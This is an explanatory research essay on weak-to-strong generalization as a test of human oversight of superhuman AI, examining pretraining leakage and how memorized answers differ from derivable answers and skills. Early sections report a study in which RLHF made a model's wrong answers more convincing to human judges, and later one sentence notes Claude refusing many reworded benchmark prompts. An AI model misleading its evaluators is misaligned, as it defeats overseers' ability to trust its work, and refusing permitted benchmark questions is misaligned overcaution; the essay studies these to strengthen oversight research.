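# Withholding answers versus withholding skills in tests of superhuman AI oversight

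## Testing human oversight with a weaker model

Weak-to-strong generalization uses existing AI systems to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers have a weaker language model label examples of a task, train a stronger model on those labels, and measure how much the stronger model outperforms the weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the method at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and researchers still use it.

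People have doubted this test from the start because the stronger model learned from a vast amount of human writing. That writing may include answers to the test questions, and it certainly includes people doing similar work. A superhuman system would have no such examples to learn from, at least for the things it did better than people. How badly this undermines the test, and what an experimenter would have to remove to fix it, are open questions.

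### Where human feedback runs out

A language model gets most of its ability from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. After pretraining, it can continue a document but doesn't readily follow instructions, so developers train it further in a step called finetuning. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

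All of this depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers couldn't reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Their feedback might then reward behavior that only looks good, a risk that *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) ties to misleading information and flattery.

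There is some evidence that RLHF can make a model's answers harder for people to judge even when the model is not superhuman. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged a model's answers to questions from before and after RLHF. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% when the reward was specific to the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% when it was general. Training made the wrong answers more convincing but did not make the model better at the task.

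Mathematics offers a more recent example of work being produced faster than people can check it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone has to read the arguments for the rest, and DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against the release, that human attention can't keep up. Checking an argument that an AI system is safe is harder still, because no comparable mechanical checker exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) counts much of AI safety research among "fuzzy" tasks, on which human approval "does not indicate correctness".

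### The setup

Even if a broadly superhuman system were available, researchers couldn't test human oversight directly by having people supervise it, because nobody would have the correct answers needed to score the results.

Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. They chose a task that people can already grade, so they had the correct answers, or ground-truth labels, throughout. The approach is called weak-to-strong generalization because humans will be "weak supervisors" relative to superhuman models, as OpenAI put it in its announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023).

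For any given task the procedure runs as follows.

1. Finetune a small pretrained model on ground-truth labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label a fresh batch of examples that it did not train on. Some of these labels will be wrong.
3. Finetune a large pretrained model on the weak supervisor's labels, errors and all. This is the strong student.
4. Finetune another copy of the large model on ground-truth labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, which stands for what the large model can do when the supervision is perfect.

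The experimenters then score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model against the ground truth on a separate test set. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on openly available models, kept four pools of data apart: ground-truth labels to train the supervisor, weak labels to train the student, more weak labels to decide when to stop training the student, and ground-truth labels for the final test. The stopping point matters because a student often improves for a while and then gets worse as it starts to learn its supervisor's mistakes. An experimenter who uses the correct answers to choose when to stop is using information a real overseer wouldn't have. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" and report the results only for comparison.

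Their own models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with roughly ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The tasks were 22 language datasets (on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment), chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT responses a human rater preferred. Students outperformed their supervisors on almost every task, but the margin varied widely between kinds of task.

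To put such margins on one scale, researchers use the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, the student gets 75%, and the strong ceiling is 90%. The student has closed 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. A PGR of 100% would mean that training on flawed labels worked as well as training on correct ones. A PGR of 0% means the student only matched its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

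PGR is a ratio, so it means little when the gap is tiny. EleutherAI excluded four datasets on which the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model were all nearly perfect, so there was almost no gap to recover. Computing the ceiling also requires ground-truth labels, so researchers can measure PGR when a weaker model stands in for human supervisors, but not when people supervise a superhuman model on a task they can't judge.

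### Eliciting rather than teaching

It is surprising that a student trained to reproduce flawed labels ends up better than the labels. A student that met this objective perfectly would copy the supervisor's mistakes, and its PGR would be 0.

Burns and colleagues answer by assuming that the strong model already has a good internal representation of the task from pretraining, and their whole setup rests on this assumption. If a model can generate complicated code, it should also have some grasp of whether that code follows the user's instructions. Because the supervisor only has to *elicit* an existing ability, rather than *teach* a new one, a rough indication of what people want may be enough.

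EleutherAI explains the same idea in terms of prior probabilities. The labels are better evidence for "predict what the weak model would say" than for "give the right answer", because they reflect the weak model's quirks. But the student has a higher prior on giving the right answer, and with limited training this prior can outweigh the evidence from the labels. Researchers in this area use the term "salience" for how readily a model settles on the intended concept rather than another that fits the same data.

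In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how much weak-to-strong training depends on pretraining. They tested hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved at intervals during its pretraining) from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Weak-to-strong training failed with early checkpoints as students but began to work with later ones, and the change was abrupt enough for them to call it a phase transition.

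Yao and colleagues also analyze a simplified mathematical model in which learning a task means finding one direction in a high-dimensional space. In that model, a large learner that starts from a random direction makes no progress even with correct labels. If pretraining has already brought it near the right direction, training on weak labels brings it closer, until the supervisor's bias stops the improvement. Other theorists have derived weak-to-strong generalization without pretraining, under special assumptions. Yao and colleagues accept those results, but their own claim is about language models.

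So the effect does seem to depend on something the model gets from pretraining, as the elicitation story predicts. But we can't tell from the checkpoints what it is. It could be general competence at the task or a memory of people's answers to the test questions.

### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues raised this problem themselves, under the name of pretraining leakage, and they describe it in two places in somewhat different words.

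In describing their method, they write that the pretraining data "implicitly contains supervision from humans", and that eliciting the strong models' abilities may be artificially easy because those models "were directly pretrained to observe strong (human-level) performance". In their closing discussion, they write that many of the test tasks may have appeared in pretraining at least indirectly, for example as questions on online forums or as slight rewordings. They think it highly likely that the pretraining text contained, in some form, questions much like those in SciQ, a dataset of simple science questions.

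A future superhuman model, by contrast, may never have observed superhuman performance, because no human was capable of it. Its best abilities could be latent, meaning that it acquired them through self-supervised learning (finding structure in raw data) or by trial and error under reinforcement learning, rather than by imitation. Latent abilities might well be harder to elicit, in which case today's scores are too optimistic.

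Pretraining leakage is the presence in the student's training text of human answers to the test task, or of examples of humans performing it. These two kinds of leakage are quite different. If the text includes a forum post that answers a particular SciQ question, the student could answer that question from memory. Without such a post, the student would have to work out the answer, but it would have learned how from thousands of pages in which people work through *other* science questions.

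Burns and colleagues clearly meant the wider sense, as one of their own experiments shows. Before training a student to predict which ChatGPT responses people preferred, they gave it some extra training on the responses alone, without the human preferences. The preferences are the answers in this task, so in principle no answers leaked. They still warned of leakage similar in kind to pretraining leakage, because some of the responses could have come from humans or stronger models, so the student could have seen good work without being told which work was good.

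Later researchers have sometimes guarded against less than this. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues built tests on chat, mathematics and code, and made sure that a model couldn't solve them simply by memorizing pretraining data. This addresses recalled answers, but the student keeps any skills it picked up from reading other people's conversations, proofs and programs.

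Leakage may also help some methods more than others. Burns and colleagues conjecture that it favors prompting (putting the question to the model directly, perhaps with a few worked examples) over finetuning, because prompting should work especially well on tasks of a kind the model has already seen in text. They didn't test this. They made one attempt to run the setup without leakage, in an image-recognition experiment whose student had never seen a classification label in pretraining.

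The other disanalogy they name is that a superhuman model trained on human data may be very good at imitating human errors, whereas today's strong models are rather bad at imitating the errors of small models. The test may therefore understate the danger of a student simply copying its supervisor.

### What makes a stand-in faithful

No stand-in resembles the real task in every respect, and none needs to. Burns and colleagues call a setup analogous if results on it do not rely on assumptions that will break down in the future. In *Testbed evals*, Joshua Clymer compares AI safety with aerospace engineering, where engineers test components in wind tunnels and pressure chambers because launching a rocket to test each one would cost too much. Clymer's "testbed" is a problem analogous to making AI systems safer but much easier to grade, and success on it should reflect success at making them safer.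 Stand-ins let researchers vet methods before anyone has to rely on them. In this report, a stand-in is *faithful* if methods that succeed on it also succeed on the real task.

This is a demand about methods, and a test with inflated scores may still partly meet it. If leakage raised every method's PGR by the same amount, the best method would still score highest, and the scores would be misleading only about whether that method was good enough. If leakage helped prompting but not finetuning, the wrong method could score highest.

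Success on a stand-in can fail to carry over. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searching for better weak-to-strong methods on a chat dataset, with success measured by PGR. Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude agents reached 0.97 in five more days. Wen and colleagues, who ran the study, then tried one of the agents' better methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had scored 0.78 on the original pair of small models, but on Sonnet 4 it gained half a point, which is within the noise.

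They attribute the failure to the strong model's untrained preference between two responses, which the method uses to correct weak labels. On the production data, that preference was too faint to correct much. They suspect that they elicited it badly, since they tried only one way of asking, so the result doesn't prove that the method can't work at scale. But the method's success on small models had depended on a strong model whose preference was easy to elicit, and that condition didn't hold in the new setting. Pretraining leakage raises the same worry, but here the experimenters had the answers and could see that something had gone wrong.

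Even a test without leakage could be unfaithful, because other things can make a stand-in too easy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied related techniques, which train a model on easier tasks or without labels. They argue that the usual datasets make these techniques look better than they are. Often nothing in the data is more salient to the model than the truth, correct and incorrect examples come in equal numbers, and every question has a definite answer. When they built datasets without these properties, no technique performed reliably well.

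An experimenter who wants to deal with leakage in particular still has to decide whether a faithful test requires removing the answers, the skill that produces them, or the human demonstrations from which the student learned the skill. If the experimenter deletes every page that answers one of the science questions, the student still has the chemistry it learned from human textbooks. If the chemistry is deleted as well, there may be nothing left to elicit, and a low score would reveal little about the supervision. The experimenter could also try to let the student keep its chemistry but have it learn that chemistry from something other than chemists' writing.

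## Stored answers, derivable answers and skills

The effect of deleting information from a model depends on how the model was getting its answers. One pupil might answer 7 × 8 from a memorized multiplication table, while another, who never learned the table, adds up eight sevens. A teacher who sees only that both wrote 56 can't tell which method each pupil used. If both pupils were made to forget the line "7 × 8 = 56", only the one who relied on the table would be unable to answer.

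A *stored answer* is one that a model reproduces because the answer, or a close variant, was in its training data. An answer can appear in the training data without being stored in this sense. For example, any large collection of web text will contain "7 × 8 = 56" many times, but a model that finds the product by adding sevens does not use that line. The ideal test would be to retrain the model without the line and its variants and see whether the answer disappears. Doing this for every question is far too expensive, so researchers usually alter the question instead. A model that has only linked "56" to questions that look like this one may still answer 56 when asked for 7 × 9.

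A *derivable answer* is one that the model has not stored but can work out from what it retains. The test is to remove the stored answer, check that the model can no longer give it immediately, and then let the model try to work it out.

A *skill* is the ability to correctly answer instances of a task that the model has never seen. A single question cannot establish a skill, because the model might have stored the answer. Testing for a skill requires a batch of new instances, preferably drawn from a set too large for anyone to have written out. For example, there are 81 million ways to multiply one four-digit number by another, so a model that correctly answers a random sample of them is not just recalling stored answers.

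Deleting the entry for 7 × 8 from a bare ten-by-ten multiplication table removes the answer, because the table contains no way of getting from the other 99 entries to the missing one. If the table's owner knows a little arithmetic, they can recover the answer from 8 × 7, or by adding 7 to 7 × 7 = 49. The pupil who adds sevens loses nothing, because that pupil had no stored entry to delete.

Now suppose we delete both the multiplication table and any method for multiplying, but keep addition. Repeated addition still gives the product: 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 56. This works for any pair of whole numbers, so the skill survives in a slower form.

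This assumes that the model still connects × with repeated addition. Without that connection, it could compute 56 but not identify it as the answer to the question. One sentence of explanation would restore the connection, so the case is close to the border between eliciting an ability and teaching one. It also assumes that the model is allowed enough steps. Adding up eight sevens takes seven additions, but adding up 8,000 seven-thousands takes 7,999, so whether an answer counts as derivable depends on how long a derivation we allow.

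### Measuring storage in bits

Researchers have often counted a text as memorized if they could get a model to produce it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, argue that this is weak evidence of memorization, because the right prompt can make a model output almost any string, and a model that can add will output sums it has never seen. Their example is a training line that gives the value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that reproduces the line may have memorized it, or may be able to calculate powers of two.

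To separate these possibilities, they compare the trained model with a *reference model* that captures the general pattern of the data. What counts as memorization is whatever the trained model can predict about a text beyond what the reference already predicts. For a single text x, their estimate comes to:

memorization in bits = log₂ [ max(p_trained(x), p_reference(x)) / p_reference(x) ]

where p is the probability that each model assigns to the text. Suppose the trained model is practically certain of the 31 digits. If the reference can do the arithmetic and is just as certain, the result is 0 bits, and the model has memorized nothing in particular. If the reference can only guess digits at random, its probability is 1 in 10³¹, and the trained model has stored about 103 bits.

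This makes "stored" a matter of degree, which seems right, but the result depends on which reference model is used. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on all of the smaller model's training data and much more. If the larger model had also memorized a line, the formula would give zero for how much of that line the smaller model had stored.

They also estimate that the GPT-style models they trained can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model). If that figure carries over to a model with 8 billion parameters, it could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. They mention one model of that size whose training text took up about seven terabytes. At that capacity, the model can't have stored most of its training text, but it could easily have stored the answers to a popular test, which take up very little space.

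### When a model can rebuild a deleted fact

Derivability also has an exact definition, from research on *unlearning*, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, for instance to comply with a privacy law. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* that a fact may follow from other facts the model keeps.

In their example, a model has learned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, that Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross, and that Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross. If the model forgets only the first fact, anyone who extracts the other two can deduce the first.

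Let K be the set of facts in the model, each written as two objects and a relation, such as (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). Let R be a set of rules for getting new facts from old ones. The rule at work here is

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

or in words: if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. (Stepchildren are an exception that the rule doesn't cover.) The *deductive closure* of K under R, written Ω(K, R), contains every fact in K plus everything that follows from them when one applies the rules over and over until nothing new turns up.

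Suppose an unlearning method targets a fact k and removes a set of facts U. The method has *deeply unlearned* k if k is not in Ω(K \ U, R), which contains the remaining facts and everything that can be derived from them. If the method removes k but k still follows from the remaining facts, the unlearning is only *superficial*.

Camila Flores's case has two remedies. Besides the target, the experimenter can delete the marriage or the fatherhood, and there is no need to delete both. Each of these pairs is a *minimal deep unlearning set*: removing it puts the target out of reach, and sparing any member of it would let the target back in. Wu and colleagues use such sets, written U*, to score a method in two ways:

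recall = the largest value of |U ∩ U*| / |U*| over all minimal sets U*

accuracy = |(K \ U*) \ U| / |K \ U*|, using the U* that gave the recall

Recall is the share of the necessary deletions that the method made, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that it kept. With just the three facts above, a method that deletes only the target has a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1, while a method that deletes all three has a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0, because it deleted the one fact it could have kept.

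For the experiment, they invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 facts about family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs), and 48 rules about families. They trained four language models (GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b) on these facts. Then they tried to make each model forget one family fact at a time, for 55 facts, using each of four methods.

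- Gradient ascent runs training backwards, making the target less probable.
- Negative preference optimization does much the same but limits how far the model drifts from the original.
- The task-vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the target and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.
- Who's Harry Potter also uses an overtrained copy, but only to adjust the model's output probabilities.

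Gradient ascent could remove the target fact with little damage to other knowledge. Deep unlearning was much less successful. No method on any model reached 80% on both recall and accuracy. At settings that gave a recall of at least 80%, the best result was gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which kept 77% of the facts it should have kept. Who's Harry Potter never kept more than 21%. In trying to forget a single relationship, the methods therefore either left much of the supporting knowledge in place or destroyed more than a fifth of the unrelated facts. Even at 80% recall, the remaining facts may be enough to derive the target.

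The damage was also worst for facts close to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent left more than 80% of the biographical facts intact but only about 60% of the family facts. Removing answers from a model before testing it would presumably do the most damage to knowledge close to the test questions, which is the knowledge the test depends on.

Wu and colleagues consider an adversary who extracts facts from the model and deduces the answer from them. A student in a weak-to-strong experiment has to make the deduction itself. It might store both facts about the Ross family but never combine them, and it would then fail the question even though the target is in the closure.

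Many real inferences also lack the strict rules that hold in family trees. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that has forgotten who runs a company but remembers that a certain person attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. No strict rule establishes that this person is the chief executive, but it's a good guess. They therefore replace the fixed rules with a judge, a powerful language model whose verdicts they checked against human experts. The judge is given the related facts that the model still holds and the model's confidence in each, and rates how strongly they support the supposedly forgotten fact. For example, a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano fails the test if it still knows that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

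On this account, whether an answer is derivable depends on the reasoner. This complicates weak-to-strong experiments, because the strong student is by design the better reasoner. A large model may easily derive an answer that a small model couldn't, even if both retain the same facts.

In September 2026 a group with some of the same members tried to do the deletion properly in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026). They search a model for chains of facts that lead to the target and discard the chains that don't really support it. They then compute a *minimum cut*, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain, where a fact weighs more the more confident the model is of it. They search both the model's answers and what they can decode from its intermediate layers. Including the intermediate layers raised the number of valid chains they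 found in one model, Gemma4-31B, from 828 to 1,376. Questioning the model alone evidently misses many of the routes to a fact.

They tested this on Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B, using five unlearning methods and 100 target facts from the Harry Potter books. The results below are for negative preference optimization with extra training on facts the model should keep. "Chains broken" is an average score from 0 to 1 for how far the unlearning disrupted the supporting chains. "Nearby facts" is the share of neighboring facts for which the model's answer did not change.

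| What the researchers removed | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby facts | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Targets and every supporting fact found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

The minimum cut is clearly the best compromise on Qwen, but it still leaves many chains intact on Gemma. Removing every supporting fact can severely damage a model. Doing so to Gemma by gradient ascent cut its score on a general reasoning test from 0.814 to zero.

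The method also weakens as the list of targets grows. On Qwen, the average score for broken chains was 0.99 with 50 targets, 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suspect that their search misses more of the chains for the added targets. A test set with thousands of questions would probably be even harder.

### Deleting a rule

In all of this work, the experimenters delete facts and hold the rules fixed. Wu and colleagues don't check whether a model contains their 48 rules, which are inferences that anyone who understands families could make. Holding the rules fixed makes sense for privacy, since people can't be made to forget how family relationships work. But a skill is much more like a rule than like a fact. In the multiplication example, the table entries belong to K and the procedure belongs to R, and the definition of deep unlearning only covers deletions from K.

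One could extend it by deleting a rule from R and checking which facts are no longer in the closure. This might achieve little, as the family rules show. Suppose we delete the rule that A's child is B if C's father is A and B's sister is C. Two of the remaining rules together give the same result in two steps. By the first, A's child is C if C's father is A. By the second, A's child is B if A's child is C and B's sister is C.

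So an experimenter can delete a rule superficially, just like a fact. Deleting it deeply means removing enough other rules that no combination of the remaining ones gives the same results. For multiplication, that means also removing addition or the connection between × and addition. By analogy with Wu and colleagues' definition, a model could be said to have lost a skill when the answers to new instances of the task no longer follow from its remaining facts and rules, within some limit on the length of the derivation.

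Even then, a model can recover a rule by learning it from examples instead of deducing it, and a weak-to-strong experiment trains the student on thousands of examples labeled by the supervisor. If the student learns multiplication afresh from these weak labels, the performance gap recovered would rise even though the student was not revealing what it already knew. Experiments that remove a whole skill have to distinguish new learning from existing knowledge.

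One small study suggests that facts and rules can be separated inside a neural network. In *Digital Metabolism*, Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) used a model with half a billion parameters and 15 facts about which country a city is in. They penalized the model for answering correctly from memory and rewarded it for answering correctly when a supplied text gave the answer. Its recall fell from 100% to 0%, but it still answered every question that came with a text. Reading an answer from a text takes little reasoning, however, and Peng and colleagues say they haven't measured whether facts separate as cleanly from mathematics.

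The separation looks doubtful in mathematics. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted the components of a model's weights by how widely the model relies on them. Components that matter for many different inputs tend to carry general abilities, while reciting memorized text relies on components that matter for only a few. The researchers removed the narrowly used components from certain layers of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and measured how much of each ability was left.

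After the edit, recitation of memorized passages fell to between 3% and 16% of its original level, while logical reasoning stayed at 95% to 106%. Recall of facts without a source text fell to between 74% and 86%, and mathematics fell further, to between 66% and 74%. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether a model of this size memorizes its sums or computes them with narrowly specialized machinery.

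An analysis that Anthropic researchers published in 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does some of both. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another looks up the last digits in what amounts to a memorized table, where 6 and 9 give a 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95.

The same table entry was also active in quite different settings, such as predicting the year of a journal article from its volume number. When the researchers replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

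Human long multiplication works like this too. To multiply 17 by 28 on paper, a pupil has to know 7 × 8. Without that one entry from the times table, the pupil gets a whole family of products wrong, including products nobody has ever written down. The clean contrast between a table and a procedure holds for a pupil who adds sevens, but a real skill may include stored answers.

### Do models recall or compute?

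The effect of removing answers depends on how often models use them. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) provides early evidence from a small model that learned to add and multiply. As a control, the researchers paired the inputs with random outputs, so that the model could only memorize them. The model then needed 1,000 passes through the data to get 87.8% of the training examples right, far more than it needed for real arithmetic, and it never improved on examples outside the training set. Learning to compute answers was therefore easier for this model than memorizing them.

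For larger models, researchers can estimate which training documents influenced an answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* using *influence functions*, which estimate how the probability of a model's output would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions in simple mathematics, which covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations.

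The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The researchers did find answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions elsewhere in the collection, in documents that ranked below the top 500.

Documents that showed how to do the calculation did rank high. Code or mathematics for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Each factual question mostly had its own set of influential documents.

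Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents the sample missed. They think this unlikely, partly because the documents that ranked high were plainly relevant. I find that persuasive for small sums, but the study doesn't extend to hard problems. Ruis and colleagues also say that a model can overfit to a test that appears often enough in its training data.

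If the pattern holds more widely, deleting answers would make a model much worse at factual questions but only slightly worse at reasoning questions. The documents that had helped it most with reasoning would remain, and many of these are records of people carrying out the procedure.

Most researchers can't rank a model's training documents, so they alter the questions. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains the reasoning behind this for school mathematics problems that models sometimes solve without writing down any steps. If researchers make a small edit that changes the right answer, a model that relies on memory should keep giving the old one. If they reword the problem without changing its meaning, a model that reasons should still succeed, whereas one that relies on memory may fail. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes another variation, which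 keeps the situation but changes the unknown. For example, 7 × 8 = ? could become 7 × ? = 56. A model may both memorize and reason, so its score on the original problems can't show which it did.

A model can fail a reworded problem for reasons other than having memorized the original. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without changing their meaning or difficulty. All five open-weight models lost accuracy. The leading closed models mostly stayed accurate, except that Claude refused many of the transformed prompts. A refusal isn't evidence of memorization, and some of the other failures came from the work of decoding the scrambled text.

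Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) use a more careful version that keeps the text natural. In *MemoReason*, they took 100 Wikipedia passages on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each passage by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, while keeping timelines in order and totals consistent. The model always sees the passage, so it never needs to remember anything.

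All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. Yet when models answered incorrectly about a fictitious passage, they rarely gave the answer that was true of the real one. Familiarity helped them, but seldom by supplying a stored answer. Deleting every test answer would therefore still leave the student with the advantage of knowing the subject.

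### Hard cases

**A new chess position.** After the opening, most chess games soon reach positions that have never occurred before, so the best move can't be a stored answer. Taken literally, the closure definition makes that move derivable by anyone who knows the rules, because chess is finite and one could in principle work through every continuation, although no computer could finish the search. Without a limit on effort, the definition wouldn't distinguish a beginner who has just learned the rules from a grandmaster.

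With a limit, the difference is clear. The grandmaster's skill is largely the ability to see which few moves deserve attention. The test is a set of new positions that a chess engine can score. A new position may still contain a familiar idea, such as a known way of trapping the king, so checking that the exact arrangement of pieces has not appeared before is not enough to ensure that a problem is new. Experiments on chess models address the separate question of whether a model needs examples of human play to acquire the skill.

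When a model predicts which of two ChatGPT responses a rater preferred, the right answer is whichever one the rater chose, whereas an arithmetic answer can be wrong even if everyone agrees on it. The recorded verdict on a particular pair could be a stored answer, and predicting verdicts on unseen pairs is a skill. The model can't derive a verdict from the two responses alone, because a different group of raters might choose differently, so it also has to know something about people.

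Removing human evidence therefore has a different effect in this task. If an experimenter deleted every trace of human taste from the training data, the student would lose the subject of the question as well as a shortcut to the answer. It's also unclear what superhuman performance would mean. A model might predict raters' preferences better than any person can, but it can't be more accurate than the rater about what the rater preferred. If the experimenter wants to know which response is *better*, the label is only evidence of that, and the dataset has no ground truth of the kind a multiplication problem has.

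Preference labels offer one unusual way to check whether a model has stored the answers. Any rater's choice is partly random, and skill can't predict the random part. A model that reliably predicted that part too must have memorized the labels.

**A problem seen only in paraphrase.** Suppose the training data never contains "7 × 8" but does contain "a week has seven days, so eight weeks have 56". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as near-exact retrieval of a sequence of text, which typically fails if the wording changes more than slightly. By that definition, the model hasn't memorized the answer to 7 × 8. The answer may well count as stored, because the definition of a stored answer includes close variants, but it is hard to say how close a variant must be.

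Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, propose that a training item duplicates a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. They searched for such duplicates in a 1% sample of the pretraining text of Olmo 3, an open model, and in all of its later training data. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises. Of the standard filters that developers use to remove test questions, the best single one removed 6.5% of the duplicates.

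They then trained models on duplicates of half of a test and measured the effect on both halves. On MuSR, a test built from long stories such as murder mysteries, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Scores on related tests mostly stayed flat, although some of those tests were a poor match. Training on passages that were only similar in topic barely helped.

This result doesn't fit neatly into any of the three definitions. The model improved on questions it had never seen in any form, so it wasn't recalling stored answers. But if the improvement doesn't carry over to other tests, the skill is very narrow, more like a knack for that test than an ability to reason about stories. New items from the same test would not distinguish the knack from the broader ability, so a test for a skill also needs items in unfamiliar formats.

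The functional criterion is also broad. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if it poses a more general problem that the same method solves, or supplies the insight that the test problem needs. By that standard, a textbook page on long multiplication could count as a duplicate of thousands of multiplication problems. An experimenter who set out to delete only the answers would then delete the lessons too.

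## The case for withholding only the answers

The simplest remedy for pretraining leakage is to withhold only the test answers from the strong student. The argument for withholding nothing more has three premises.

1. On a superhuman task, there are no human answers for the system to recall.
2. A superhuman system would still have the skill to work out the answers.
3. The problem under study is how to get the system to use that skill as people intend.
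4. So a faithful stand-in removes the human answers and keeps the skill.

Burns and colleagues don't put the argument this way, but they rely on something close to it. They hope weak labels will elicit knowledge a strong model already has, and they consider one of their experiments free of leakage because its student model had never been exposed to a label.

An experimenter who accepts the argument can often write new questions instead of building a new model. For SciQ, that means replacing any question whose answer the student may have memorized, while leaving the student's knowledge of chemistry intact. Questions whose answers the student can derive can stay, since working them out is the skill the student is meant to keep.

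### Are there really no answers to recall?

A superhuman system will have read a great deal of human writing about the things overseers care about, such as honesty, harm and what it means to follow an instruction. If an overseer asks whether a program is safe, the system can draw on thousands of human discussions of unsafe programs. A test that removed all such material might be harder than the real problem.

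This objection to premise 1 rests on confusing a general standard with a verdict on one case. When a system has just produced a million-line program, nobody has written down whether that program is safe. That verdict is the answer, while understanding what makes programs unsafe is part of the skill. A test that withholds verdicts but not standards is therefore close to the superhuman case.

Other AI systems may also have written down superhuman answers. In 2026, OpenAI released solutions to open problems, and a model trained in 2027 could recall those solutions. But the system that first found them could not have recalled them, and someone had to supervise it. Premise 1 is about systems in that position.

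### Does the system have the right skill?

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition if the task is to produce something, such as a proof, but overseers mostly want judgments about what a system has produced. Burns and colleagues assume that a model able to write complicated code can also judge it, but this is only an intuition. A system trained by trial and error might write code that passes every test without having any usable representation of whether the code is safe, in which case weak labels about safety could not elicit one.

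The best reply is to limit the argument to tasks for which the system has the skill. If the system lacks the skill, no method based on elicitation can work, and overseers need another approach, such as breaking the work into pieces that people can check.

That seems right, but it limits what the test can show. In an experiment, the strong ceiling confirms that the model has the skill. Nobody can compute that ceiling for a real superhuman task, so even an excellent score on the stand-in doesn't guarantee that the real system has a skill to elicit.

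### Do weak labels only elicit?

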